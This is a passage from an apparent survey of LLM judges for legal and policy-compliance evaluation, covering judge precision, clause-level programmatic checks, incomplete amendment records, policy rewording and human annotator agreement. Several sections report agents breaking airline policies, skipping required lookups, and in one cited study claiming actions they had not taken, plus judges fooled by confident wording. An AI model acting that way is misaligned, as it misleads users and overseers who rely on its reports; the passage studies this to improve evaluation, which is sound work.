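*Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 38/159, or 24%. Flagging every instance would have given a precision of 42/207, or 20%. Precision would be lower if violations were rarer. If the agent violated a policy in 5% of instances and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

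The judge's precision also varied by policy: 65% for premium options, 18% for pricing codes, 12% for round trips and 0% for confirmation, the only one of the four that the researchers had rated critical. In an earlier check on 50 conversations, repeated calls to the judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time, so this judge too was reliable but not valid.

These errors affected training because the judge's flags earned the simulated customer a reward. Under one of the three training methods, flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that searched the log for changes made without prior confirmation found none. The researchers rescored their results with programs for all 20 policies. The best trained models' coverage, the share of policies for which they had provoked at least one violation, fell from 60% to 55%, but the ranking of the methods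 did not change. The programs may miss violations that depend on meaning, but they can't reward a customer for a change the agent never made.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Unlike the other judge, Im's judge had to decide whether a whole episode had succeeded. If a customer asks for a cancellation and gets one, most of the transcript points to success, and a judge without the policy may be unable to tell that the airline forbids it. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini also passed all 11 forbidden writes when it had the policy.

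Confident language from the agent may be another cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 tau2-bench runs and tested five judges on a sample that included cases where the agent claimed to have done something it had not. Transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, regardless of what had happened. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 65%, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Im's cases differ somewhat, since an agent that reports a forbidden cancellation is telling the truth, but a cheerful message that the task is done could easily affect the judge in the same way.

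The *PROBE* judge looked for violations of one policy at a time, and all four policies were about what the agent says or fails to say. The round-trip policy applies only when a return is plausible, but every message that doesn't suggest a round trip looks like a possible violation. The confirmation policy applies only when the agent changes something, which this agent rarely did. In one evaluation, the agent made 461 searches but only nine holds or bookings. The judge seems to have looked for missing words without first checking whether the policy applied.

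This explanation is partly a guess, because the two studies used different policies and judges. But in *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of error in a single model. They generated 318 customer-service conversations and secretly changed some of the agent's instructions, so they knew which of its messages broke the real guidelines. GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. The violations were unusually hard to spot because the researchers had searched for ones that another LLM judge missed.

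They then sorted GPT-5's errors by hand. In 180 of the 256 errors on messages that broke a guideline, GPT-5 matched the message to the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the procedure. In another 41, it accepted something similar to the required behaviour, such as carrying on the conversation when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person. On messages that followed the guidelines, it sometimes demanded exact wording that no guideline required, or invented a dependency between two steps. Finding the applicable guideline is therefore a large part of the task, and a judge that gets the whole policy at once has to do it for every message.

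### Checking one clause at a time

As a remedy, Im proposes turning each clause into a condition that a program can check against events in the log, much like the clauses of a rule reference. For the confirmation policy, the program would find every write and look for an earlier message in which the customer agreed to it. A person or a model might still have to decide whether "sounds good" counts as agreement, but a conversation without a write would require no judgment. This would have prevented the *PROBE* judge's false alarms about confirmation.

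*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of this kind for tau2-bench's airline policy. It uses a tool called ToolGuard, which has a language model generate a short program for each type of write. For a cancellation, the program looks up the reservation and checks, for example, whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The check runs these programs on logs of finished conversations. Whenever a program needs a fact, the check searches the log to see whether the agent looked it up, or found it in some equivalent way, before making the write.

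This reveals errors that don't appear in the final database. Suppose the agent pays Ana without checking whether the benefit office paid late. She is entitled, so the result is correct, but the agent would have paid Ben too if he had told the same story. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss. Across six models, they found near-misses in 8% to 17% of the runs that included a write. Agents most often failed to check that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted writes instead of runs. An ordinary agent skipped a required lookup for 25% of the writes in successful airline runs and 48% in successful retail runs.

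The checking code can also be wrong. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to search the logs, and one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to test both versions. Both found every near-miss. Claude Sonnet 4's version raised no false alarms, but only 35% to 41% of the flags from GPT-5.1 Codex's version were correct. The perfect result comes from roughly 28 near-misses, and the researchers used the same runs to pick the better version, so it may not hold up elsewhere. Without the hand labels, they could have chosen the worse version and reported more than twice as many near-misses.

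An LLM judge is still the practical choice for clauses about wording or tone. Sharma and colleagues gave each family of rules to a separate judge, and people who checked 13 of the flags for one family found them all correct. However, the flags ranged in severity from skipped identity checks to an agent's remark that an itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. An agent could also lose points under two families for the same mistake. A count of flags for each clause, listed with the clause's severity, is therefore more useful than a single total.

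Clause-level checks would also allow tests with matched pairs, like those for written answers. A researcher could take an episode in which the agent cancels an uninsured booking made 20 hours earlier and change only the booking time, to 30 hours earlier. If the policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking or with insurance, the judge should pass the first episode and fail the second. The booking time must appear in the transcript, or the judge cannot tell the episodes apart.

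*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look acceptable given the agent's context but break a policy because of information stored elsewhere. For example, the housing office might limit tenants to one relocation payment and keep records of earlier payments in a separate system. A judge would need those records as well as the log to check that clause.

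Other violations are visible only across several steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. If a company allows at most $500 in refunds per customer and an agent grants three refunds of $200, a check that looks at each refund separately will pass all three. To catch the violation, the check has to add up all the customer's refunds, including any from earlier conversations.

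## Deciding what to show the judge

An LLM judge needs the relevant facts to apply a rule, but more material doesn't always improve its verdicts. Im found this when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy document.

Suppose a letter tells Ana that she doesn't qualify because she owes three months' rent. The letter is wrong, because a late benefit payment caused the arrears. Someone who wants this letter graded has several options:

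| What the judge gets | What it still has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case and the letter | Remember the rule and apply it | It doesn't know the late-benefit clause |
| The rule text as well | Find the relevant clauses and apply them | It overlooks a clause or applies an irrelevant one |
| A model solution | Compare the letter with the solution | It rejects a sound letter that argues differently |
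| A rubric derived from the law | Check the letter against each point | The points add up to a good mark for a wrong decision |
| The result of a lookup | Compare the letter with the result | The record has a gap, and the judge repeats it |
| Nothing, because a program does the grading | – | The program can't follow the reasons |

### An amendment record with missing entries

Suppose the legislature raises the arrears limit from two months to three, but the housing office's list of amendments omits the change. A tenant who owes two and a half months' rent then receives a letter of refusal citing the old version of the rule. The judge is shown both versions, along with a line from the list that gives the old one as still in force, and could follow either version.

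Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this situation with internet standards. They had first tried Indian rooftop-solar rules, but the publisher of the internet standards keeps an index of which document replaced which, so nobody has to label the answers. The standards are numbered documents called RFCs. In 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email. From 48 such replacements, they generated answers to questions of the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?":

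- A *fault* cites the old document for a date after its replacement.
- A *control* cites the new document for the same date.
- A *date control* cites the old document for a date before the new one existed, so the answer is correct.
- A *decoy* cites an older document that a newer one updated without replacing, so this answer is correct too.

The date controls are meant to expose judges that object to anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of 48 date controls. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. This requirement matters most when the judge has little information. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citation but neither document, it objected to all 24 faults in the pilot but gave the right reason for only 11.

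In the main experiment, the four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating the replacement. When they also saw a correct line from the amendment record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that looks up the cited document in the record would catch all 48.

Shah and colleagues then removed half the links, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as in force. These are the judges' catches on those 24 faults:

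| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did much worse with the damaged record than with no record. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different random half of the links, although 12 links were in both halves. The judges made no comment on nearly all the faults they missed. On the email standard, all four judges caught the fault from the texts, but three missed it once the record listed RFC 2821 as in force.

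False statements in the record can't fully explain this. "No replacement recorded" is true even if the record has a gap, and using that wording didn't restore the catches. It was also reasonable to rely on the record, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete.

When warned that the record might omit replacements, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had flagged none of the 48 decoys with the "in force" line, but they flagged 8 and 6 with the warning, the same numbers as with no record. These judges seem to have responded to the warning by disregarding the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

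In a later run, the judges could also report that the record and the evidence conflicted. Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges each did so on three at most. Some of Gemini's silent passes therefore occurred because the earlier reply format had no option for reporting a conflict. Adding that option takes little work, but it would have helped little with the other three judges.

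### What the judge adds to a lookup

A judge that follows an incomplete record has the same gaps as the record. Let c be the share of replacements that the record contains and g the share of the missing ones that the judge catches anyway. If the judge catches everything in the record, then:

share caught = c + (1 − c) × g

A lookup alone catches a share c of the faults, so a judge that catches a share g of the rest adds only (1 − c) × g. For Gemini, c is 1/2 and g is 1/24, which gives 25 of 48 faults, one more than the lookup alone. Gemma caught 23, one fewer than the lookup.

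The record and the texts are more useful apart. A program could look up each citation first, and the judge could then read the texts of whatever the program did not flag, without seeing the record. Shah and colleagues didn't run this arrangement, but their counts show what it would have caught:

| Judge | Faults caught by the judge with the damaged record (of 48) | Faults caught by a lookup, then the judge without the record (of 48) |
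|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 37 |

When the judges saw only the texts, without the record, they raised more false alarms, flagging between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys. Many legal amendments change part of a law and leave the rest in force, so in some collections these false alarms could outnumber the correct flags. It would be sensible to have a person check each case where the judge disagrees with the record, instead of rejecting the answer automatically.

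Replacements may also be harder for the judges to spot in law than in internet standards. A new RFC often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract. On the 15 replacements where the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 faults from the texts and Claude caught 7. An amending statute that reads "in clause 2, for 'two' substitute 'three'" shares little wording with the statute it amends.

A nearly complete record makes a weak judge hard to detect. If the record contains 95% of the replacements, a judge that copies it scores at least 95%. To find out what the judge contributes, a tester has to remove some replacements from the record and score the judge separately on those cases.

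### The same policy in different words

Even when the rule text is complete and current, someone has to decide how to arrange it. For example, the late-benefit exception could follow the arrears clause or go in a list of exceptions at the top.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* measures how much such choices matter for judges that classify the actions of AI agents as safe or unsafe. The researchers had a language model rewrite a safety policy without changing its meaning. The rewrites changed the sentence structure, swapped expressions such as "must not" and "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions into a section at the front.

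Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points: the strength of the obligations, the scope, the exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the level of risk that counts as a violation. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged.

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays exactly the same, so the researchers ran the original prompt three times for each case. The *excess flip rate* subtracts this baseline noise:

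excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share of pairs of identical runs that disagree

For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions changed about 14% of the verdicts. Identical runs disagreed 5% of the time, which leaves an excess of 9.1%.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Vocabulary | Exceptions moved | Baseline noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
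| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

The paper's headline figure is "up to 9.1%", but the figure for Gemini is 10.4%. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on the other three small judges, which is a concern for law because so much depends on exceptions.

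The researchers also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, and between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges react to real changes and cosmetic ones "with comparable strength". Their results don't support this, since the cosmetic changes altered about 10% of verdicts at most. But changing even a few percent of verdicts is enough to reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

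GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier-scale judge, had no excess flips. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips (not of its verdicts) were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, and half the cases in the main sample with human labels for ambiguity were clear, so about 30% of flips would fall into this category if they landed at random. The rating therefore probably reflects the judge's ordinary noise, which a majority vote over several runs could reduce.

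Agreement across wordings doesn't show that the verdict is correct. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge called the refusal unsafe in every run of the original prompt. When the researchers moved the exceptions to the front, the verdict changed to safe. They count this change as a measurement failure, but the new verdict looks correct.

With a rule reference, a designer can tell which wording produces more correct verdicts. The designer of the relocation test could write the rule in two ways, run the judge on the same cases with each, and keep the better version. The final test should use new cases, because the winning version may have done better on the old ones by chance. The results for one policy may not hold for another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest overall excess flip rate of the four small judges under the main policy and the highest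 under a second policy.

### Rubrics built from legal reasoning

With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to work out what a good answer contains. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, bases its rubric on the standard form of a German legal opinion, which states the issue, defines the requirement, applies it to the facts and concludes. The parts of the rubric based on these steps carry 90 of the 100 points.

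A court's judgment can supply a more specific rubric. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* presents LEGIT, a dataset that turns 24,406 Korean judgments into trees of issues. In one case, the family of someone found dead with a rice cake in their mouth claimed on an accident insurance policy. The claim for money is at the top of the tree, and the insurer's duty to pay is below it. That duty depends in turn on whether the death was sudden and fortuitous and whether choking caused it. The court accepted the first point but found too little evidence of choking, so it dismissed the claim.

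For each issue, the judge checks whether the response raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. The correct final order earns 5 points, raising the issues earns up to 2, and resolving them correctly earns up to 3. The researchers kept only cases in which the law determines the final order, which excluded discretionary decisions such as sentencing.

Two groups of lawyers graded 44 responses this way, and their scores agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can give more weight to larger disagreements. GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. The judges were more lenient than the lawyers because they tended to accept a legal concept that resembled the correct one.

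LEGIT also had the same models read the full judgment and give each response a single score from 0 to 10. Most pairs of models agreed less on this score than when they graded issue by issue. For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, agreement was 0.26 on the single score and 0.82 issue by issue. RGDT-Bench left open whether its judges lacked a reference or needed smaller questions. In LEGIT the models had the court's conclusions both times, so smaller questions seem to help on their own. However, the comparison only measures how much the models agree with each other, so it doesn't show whether their grades are more accurate.

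Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, split up the answer instead of the reference. Their judge sees a contract, a question and an answer, but needs no reference answer. It breaks the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any important points that are missing.

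Suppose Ana's letter also mentions that her tenancy was long enough and that the landlord ended it. The tags would be:

| Legal data point | Tag |
|---|---|
| The tenancy lasted long enough | correct |
| The landlord ended it | correct |
| The arrears disqualify her | incorrect |
| A late benefit payment excuses the arrears | missing |

The correctness score is correct points / (correct + incorrect points), here 2/3. The relevance score is the F1 of precision, correct / (correct + irrelevant), and recall, correct / (correct + missing). Precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. The letter scores 67% for correctness and 80% for relevance even though it refuses a tenant who qualifies. LEGIT's scoring limits this problem by giving half the points to the final order. For a test against a rule reference, reporting the decision separately, without averaging it with the rest, is simpler.

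LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.70 on a public set of contracts, but at only 0.26 on a private one. None of the other automatic methods exceeded about 0.2 on either set. Most of the researchers work for Robin AI, a legal AI company, and the private contracts are its own.

Splitting answers into data points also helped people agree, at least about facts. Two experts agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they graded answers on a five-point scale and 88% of the time when they tagged data points. Nearly all the answers were correct, so some of the improvement may come from replacing five grades with simple tags. Agreement on relevance rose only from 53% to 54%.

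### Control answers

A tester can check whether a judge uses its rubric or model solution properly by having it grade answers that should get a known mark. The judges in *GPBam* see the exam case, a model solution and the essay. For each of the 81 cases, the researchers also had them grade the model solution, the model solution to a different case, and a copy of the facts. The three judges' median scores for these answers were 100, 0 and 0, respectively.

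These controls show that the judges don't reward every polished piece of legal German. But the researchers acknowledge that the controls test only the ends of the scale, and that a judge with the model solution in front of it can spot an answer to the wrong case without any legal judgment. The judges disagreed far more about good essays. Their average scores for Claude Opus 5 ranged from 70 to 90, but were within 5 points of each other for each of the four weakest models.

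A more useful control would be a nearly perfect answer. The tester could take a correct letter to Ana, introduce an error only in the step about the late benefit payment, and check that the mark falls. The tester could also include a correct letter that argues in a different order from the model solution. If its mark falls too, the judge is rewarding resemblance to the model solution. The tester also can't assume that the judge relies on the model solution at all, since Shah and colleagues cite research in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

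### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Some rubric questions don't need a language model. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check texts from two simulated human-resources applications, such as performance reviews of at most 200 words. Each judge answered every question 90 times, and more than 99% of the verdicts were the same from run to run.

The explanations were much less stable. For each question, Shergadwala grouped a judge's explanations by content and measured the share in the largest group. That share was 19% for the 200-word limit, because the judges kept reporting different word counts for the same text, and 99% for a question about whether a review contained a specific phrase.

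The 19% is a harsh measure. If the judge reports 185 words in one run and 192 in another, both numbers support the same verdict but are treated as different reasons. The largest group also tends to shrink as the number of runs grows, and over five runs it was 33%. Still, an explanation with an invented number is no use to someone checking the decision. A judge that adds up Ana's rent arrears itself could refuse her in every run but give a different total each time.

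Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can verify, and LLM judges only for questions of meaning. For the relocation test, a program could calculate the months of rent owed and put the number in the judge's prompt. The judge would still have to apply the arrears clause and its exception, so the number reveals less of the answer than the reference verdict would.

The study left out conditional instructions, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention the bonus". If the text doesn't mention a bonus, a judge that can't check eligibility can't tell whether the omission is right. Most legal rules have this form, so the stability figures may not apply to them. A rule reference can supply the missing fact about eligibility.

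### Programs in place of judges

*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes going further and replacing the judge with programs in which a language model has written its grading logic. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, tested a fuller version of this system, called PAJAMA. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python programs based on ten rubrics, and PAJAMA kept the ones that did best on a small set of labelled examples. Each program scores two answers and votes for the better one, or abstains if the scores are close. A statistical model then combines the votes.

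The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They matched a small open model, OLMo-2-13B, and ran 47 times as fast. Labelling 20,000 pairs cost about $7, compared with $364 for GPT-4. The programs can also pass uncertain pairs to an LLM judge. Combined with one 7-billion-parameter model, they reached 82.2%.

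Programs also score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Anyone can read a program, and a developer can change a criterion by editing the code instead of paying a model to grade everything again.

But readable code can still reward the wrong things. When Huang and colleagues added formatting such as markdown and emojis to one of two equally good answers, the verdict changed in 23% of cases. A coding agent then removed the bonuses for lists and headings, which reduced the rate of changed verdicts to 14%. However, the formatted answer then won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

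The larger problem for law is what the programs measure. One program in the paper assesses "logical coherence" by comparing the words in different parts of an answer, with penalties for contradictions and for text that breaks off. Suppose Ana and Ben get the same letter promising the payment, which is right only for Ana. The programs process each tenant's question along with the letter, but the questions differ by only one sentence, so the scores would probably be almost identical. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about this kind of error because they measure agreement with preferences, which came from GPT-4 in at least two of the datasets.

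A rule reference is also a program, but it applies the law to coded facts instead of measuring the text of an answer. If the assistant has to put its decision in a fixed field, the rule reference can grade that field without an LLM judge. If the assistant writes an ordinary letter, a language model has to extract the decision and the stated grounds before a program can compare them with the reference, as in RGDT-Bench. Neither kind of program can answer questions such as whether Ana could understand from the letter why she qualifies.

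## Choosing who checks the reference: lay readers, trained annotators or lawyers

Every rule reference depends on people. Someone has to read Ana's file, decide what "arrears exceed two months" means, and confirm that the program handles her case correctly. Lawyers are expensive, so researchers often do this work themselves or hire students. Whether their work is good enough depends mostly on the question they have to answer.

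### Four questions

| Question | Example from the relocation rule | Is agreement among lay readers a fair standard? |
|---|---|---|
| What are the facts? | When did the benefit office pay? | Usually, if the file contains the answer |
| What does the rule mean? | Does "two months" measure the amount owed or the age of the debt? | Only if the law itself depends on ordinary understanding |
| Does the verdict follow? | Is a tenant with these facts entitled on this reading? | No, although lay readers can help to check it |
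| How good are the reasons? | Does the letter justify the refusal? | For clarity, but not for legal soundness |

Facts are the easiest part of the reference for non-lawyers to check. Karp and colleagues, who gave language models the Polish procurement exam, also prepared data on 101 procurement appeals to test whether models could check formal requirements, such as whether an appeal arrived in time. One researcher compared the dates with the official abstract of each case, calculated the deadline from the legal basis in the abstract, and looked up the case protocol if the entries conflicted. This work requires care more than legal training, and checkers can settle any dispute by consulting the protocol. Condition D of the relocation rule is harder to check because, if a tenant also lost a job in the month when the benefit came late, two readers can agree on every date and still disagree about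 what caused the arrears.

Lay readers are the right people to ask about meaning when a legal rule depends on how ordinary people understand a text. A rule against notices that mislead tenants, for example, depends on how tenants read them. A survey of users shows what they think a privacy policy lets the company do with their data. What the policy actually permits is a separate question, and the answer may depend on definitions and statutes that users have never seen.

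The wording of the question matters too. In Fuller's example of a passenger who nods off in a station where sleeping is forbidden, a panel could be asked whether he was asleep, whether he broke the rule, or whether the police should have arrested him. The majority could answer each question differently. If the panel answers the last question when the designer meant the second, a program that applies the rule literally will look wrong. The designer can guard against this by asking the lay panel and a few lawyers all three questions about the same cases. If the two groups agree about when someone broke the rule, the lay panel can probably handle more cases of that kind.

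A majority vote can't settle whether a verdict follows from the rule and the facts. If nine out of ten readers forget the late-benefit clause, Ana is still entitled. But lay readers can work through the clauses by hand, and any answer that differs from the program's is a reason to recheck the case.

Tenants know best whether they can follow the reasons in a letter, but they usually can't tell whether it relies on a provision that doesn't apply.

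### The rooftop-solar case study

Shah and colleagues ran into several of these problems at once when they first tried their test of outdated citations on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels. They collected 111 regulations and other official documents from eight jurisdictions and generated applications, each with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a record from the distribution company. A short program, called a rule function, determined the correct decision, usually by checking a single rule with limits quoted from the text.

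Two of the authors, both with backgrounds in computing and neither with legal training, then checked the cases. For each application, they decided whether to approve it, at which stage it failed if it did, and which clauses determined the outcome. They divided most of the work but both labelled the same 20 cases:

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 80% | 0.60 |
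| Stage at which the application fails | 85% | 0.79 |
| Exact set of deciding clauses | 15% | 0.14 |

With only twenty cases, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at 56% to 94% for the decision and 3% to 38% for the clauses. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement about clauses came only from notation, such as "cl-4.2" versus "cl-4(2)", and a list of clauses to tick would have prevented it. Sometimes several sets of clauses supported the same outcome. Exact matching is also strict, since it counts two readers as disagreeing if they choose the same three clauses but differ on a fourth.

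Still, two readers can reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose one refuses a tenant because the tenancy lasted only eight months, and the other refuses the same tenant because of the arrears. Their decisions will differ once someone changes one of those facts, as a designer does when building matched pairs.

The answer key was a bigger problem than the readers. A third author, who had led the work on the AI-assisted pipeline behind the key, settled the readers' disagreements without looking at the key. The settled outcome differed from the key in 18 of 60 cases, 13 times on the decision and 5 times on the stage. In the mismatches the authors inspected, the readers had relied on a second clause, often from a newer document, that the rule function didn't check. In one case, the key listed an application as approved because it met a limit on transformer capacity, but the readers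 rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation.

Two people without legal training found a flaw in the encoding that the pipeline had missed. No lawyer checked their work, so they may have misread some of the clauses, and the study can't show whether lawyers would have agreed more often. Inconsistent notation would have caused lawyers trouble too.

Two other checks failed. The plan required 95% of a sample of supposedly correct answers to be correct, but the readers accepted only 23 of 40. It also required the automatic scorer to agree with a person on 95% of replies, but they agreed on only 70%. In all 15 disagreements, the scorer had followed the written scoring rule, so Shah and colleagues did not change it and concluded that people find the rule hard to apply.

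A key like this makes it hard to tell what a judge got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, given the amendment record, objected to 37 of 42 "correct" answers, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the cited clause was still in force. Some of these objections may be false alarms, and others may concern the omissions that the human readers noticed.

The choice of cases also affected the results. Shah and colleagues dropped the 18 cases with disputed outcomes but kept 36 in which only the clauses were in dispute. Their original plan would have dropped those too, leaving six. They scored each method by its correct catches minus its false alarms. Qwen 2.5 14B with the record scored 11 points below a simple lookup in the same record on all 42 cases, but 17 points above it on the six undisputed cases. Neither difference is reliable, but it's a bad sign that the ranking of the two methods depends on which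 disputed cases are kept. Shah and colleagues were right to base none of their main findings on this study.

### Starting from an official answer

Readers without legal training have an easier job if an authority has already answered the question. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law, built from 876 questions on a government petition portal and the National Fire Agency's answers. The answers cite the relevant provisions as plain text, so the researchers used a search program to find candidate provisions. All the researchers, who work at a graduate school of data science, then independently compared the candidates with each answer and settled on the matches.

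One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area that determines whether a storey is "windowless", a classification that affects which fire equipment the building needs. A lay reader could easily check only the decree that defines windowless storeys. The agency's answer also uses the building rules, under which floor area is measured from the centre lines of the walls.

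Here the agency interprets the law and the researchers only match citations to provisions, whereas the readers in the solar study had to find the relevant clauses, interpret them and apply them to the facts. High agreement between people who match citations shows that they match reliably, but it is very weak evidence that they could answer the question about the corridor on their own.

An agency's answer can also be wrong or out of date. A court may reject it, or the code it cites may no longer apply. South Korea, for example, split its fire-safety code in two in 2022. The reference should record who gave each answer and when.

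### How far lawyers agree

Legal reasoning rarely comes with an official grade, so researchers ask lawyers to grade it. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the *LEXAM* benchmark from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and had three legal experts mark the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or were working on a doctorate.

The experts' marks correlated at 0.70 on average, but their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. Kappa can be lower partly because a constant difference in strictness reduces it without affecting correlation. Two experts' marks differed by 1.95 points on average, about the difference between a 6 and an 8.

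German graders may be closer together than their best-known figure suggests. *BenGER* reports a mock exam in which the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, but 42% of grades fell within one point of the script's mean. A range across 15 or 16 graders tends to look large because it depends only on the two most extreme grades. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 6.47 corresponds to a gap of about 2 points between two graders picked at random. That is 12% of the 18-point scale, compared with about 20% in Zurich.

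In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) report good agreement between two licensed Greek lawyers who graded language models' answers to 87 bar exam questions on facts, cited articles and analysis. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74. It probably helped that the lawyers had guided the design of the scoring system, so they already shared an understanding of it. The models also varied a lot in quality, which probably made agreement easier, because it's easier to agree on a ranking when some answers are plainly bad.

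The lawyers had also highlighted the passages in each model answer that a good answer should cover. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether these highlights helped LLM judges, using a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares how confidently two graders prefer one system to the other, and 1 is a perfect score. With the highlights, GPT-4.1 mini's score against the lawyers rose from 0.72 to 0.86. The lawyers scored 0.85 against each other. The score of the smallest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 0.54 to 0.37. Highlighting a model answer takes much less time than writing a detailed marking scheme, so it seems a good use of a lawyer's time if the judge is capable enough to benefit.

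The students in the human-rights study by Raina and colleagues had a much lower alpha, 0.09 for how thorough the analyses were, compared with 0.41 among the three LLM judges. Because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, there is a limit to how well any judge can match them. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's rating, the reliability of the average of three is:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

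A judge that perfectly predicted the ratings of a very large panel of such students would still correlate with this average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.16. The ceiling of 0.48 is a rough estimate because the alpha is uncertain, but it makes GPT-5.5's result look fairly respectable. The judges did not always agree with each other either. Their alpha for conciseness was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

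The students compared each analysis with the court's own, which isn't always a fair standard. In a case about material sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because the parties didn't dispute it. The model, which had no access to the parties' submissions, leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may explain the difference. They also criticise the answer for being vague, which is a fairer complaint.

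Hiring experts doesn't guarantee careful grading. Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, recruited experts to rate section headings for briefs to the US Supreme Court. The experts reached little consensus, and some gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected them of using AI. The team then shuffled the experts' ratings with the LLM judge's and paraphrased the reasons to hide who wrote them, and one qualified author scored the ratings from 1 to 5. For headings that summarise an argument, the LLM judge's ratings averaged 4.6, while the human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For headings that fill a gap in an argument, the LLM judge averaged 4.9 and the human raters between 3.1 and 4.3.

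Woo and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge is more reliable than the human raters. That conclusion depends on one person's view of which ratings looked fair, and language models are good at writing plausible reasons. The judge also rated GPT-4o's headings at 4.3 on average, while the lawyers' original headings averaged about 3.5 before the researchers removed the low-scoring ones. GPT-4o may have written better headings, but no rule could settle whether it did.

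Some experts have authority as well as expertise. The committee for the Polish procurement exam, for example, decides who passes. When GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee had failed, it was wrong about the result, even if other lawyers would have marked them differently. Karp and colleagues had taken GPT-4o's eight marking criteria, including 30 points each for legal provisions and factual analysis, from the committee's documents, so it was applying the same scheme. The committee's marks are a fair standard for predicting who passes the exam, but they don't settle what procurement law requires on a disputed point.

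Lawyers may rank answers better by comparing pairs than by scoring with a rubric, as the attorneys did on JudgmentBench. Checking a reference calls for a narrower question, such as whether a response meets a written list of requirements. Legal professionals had to decide that question when they reviewed RGDT-Bench's labels.

### The alternative annotator test

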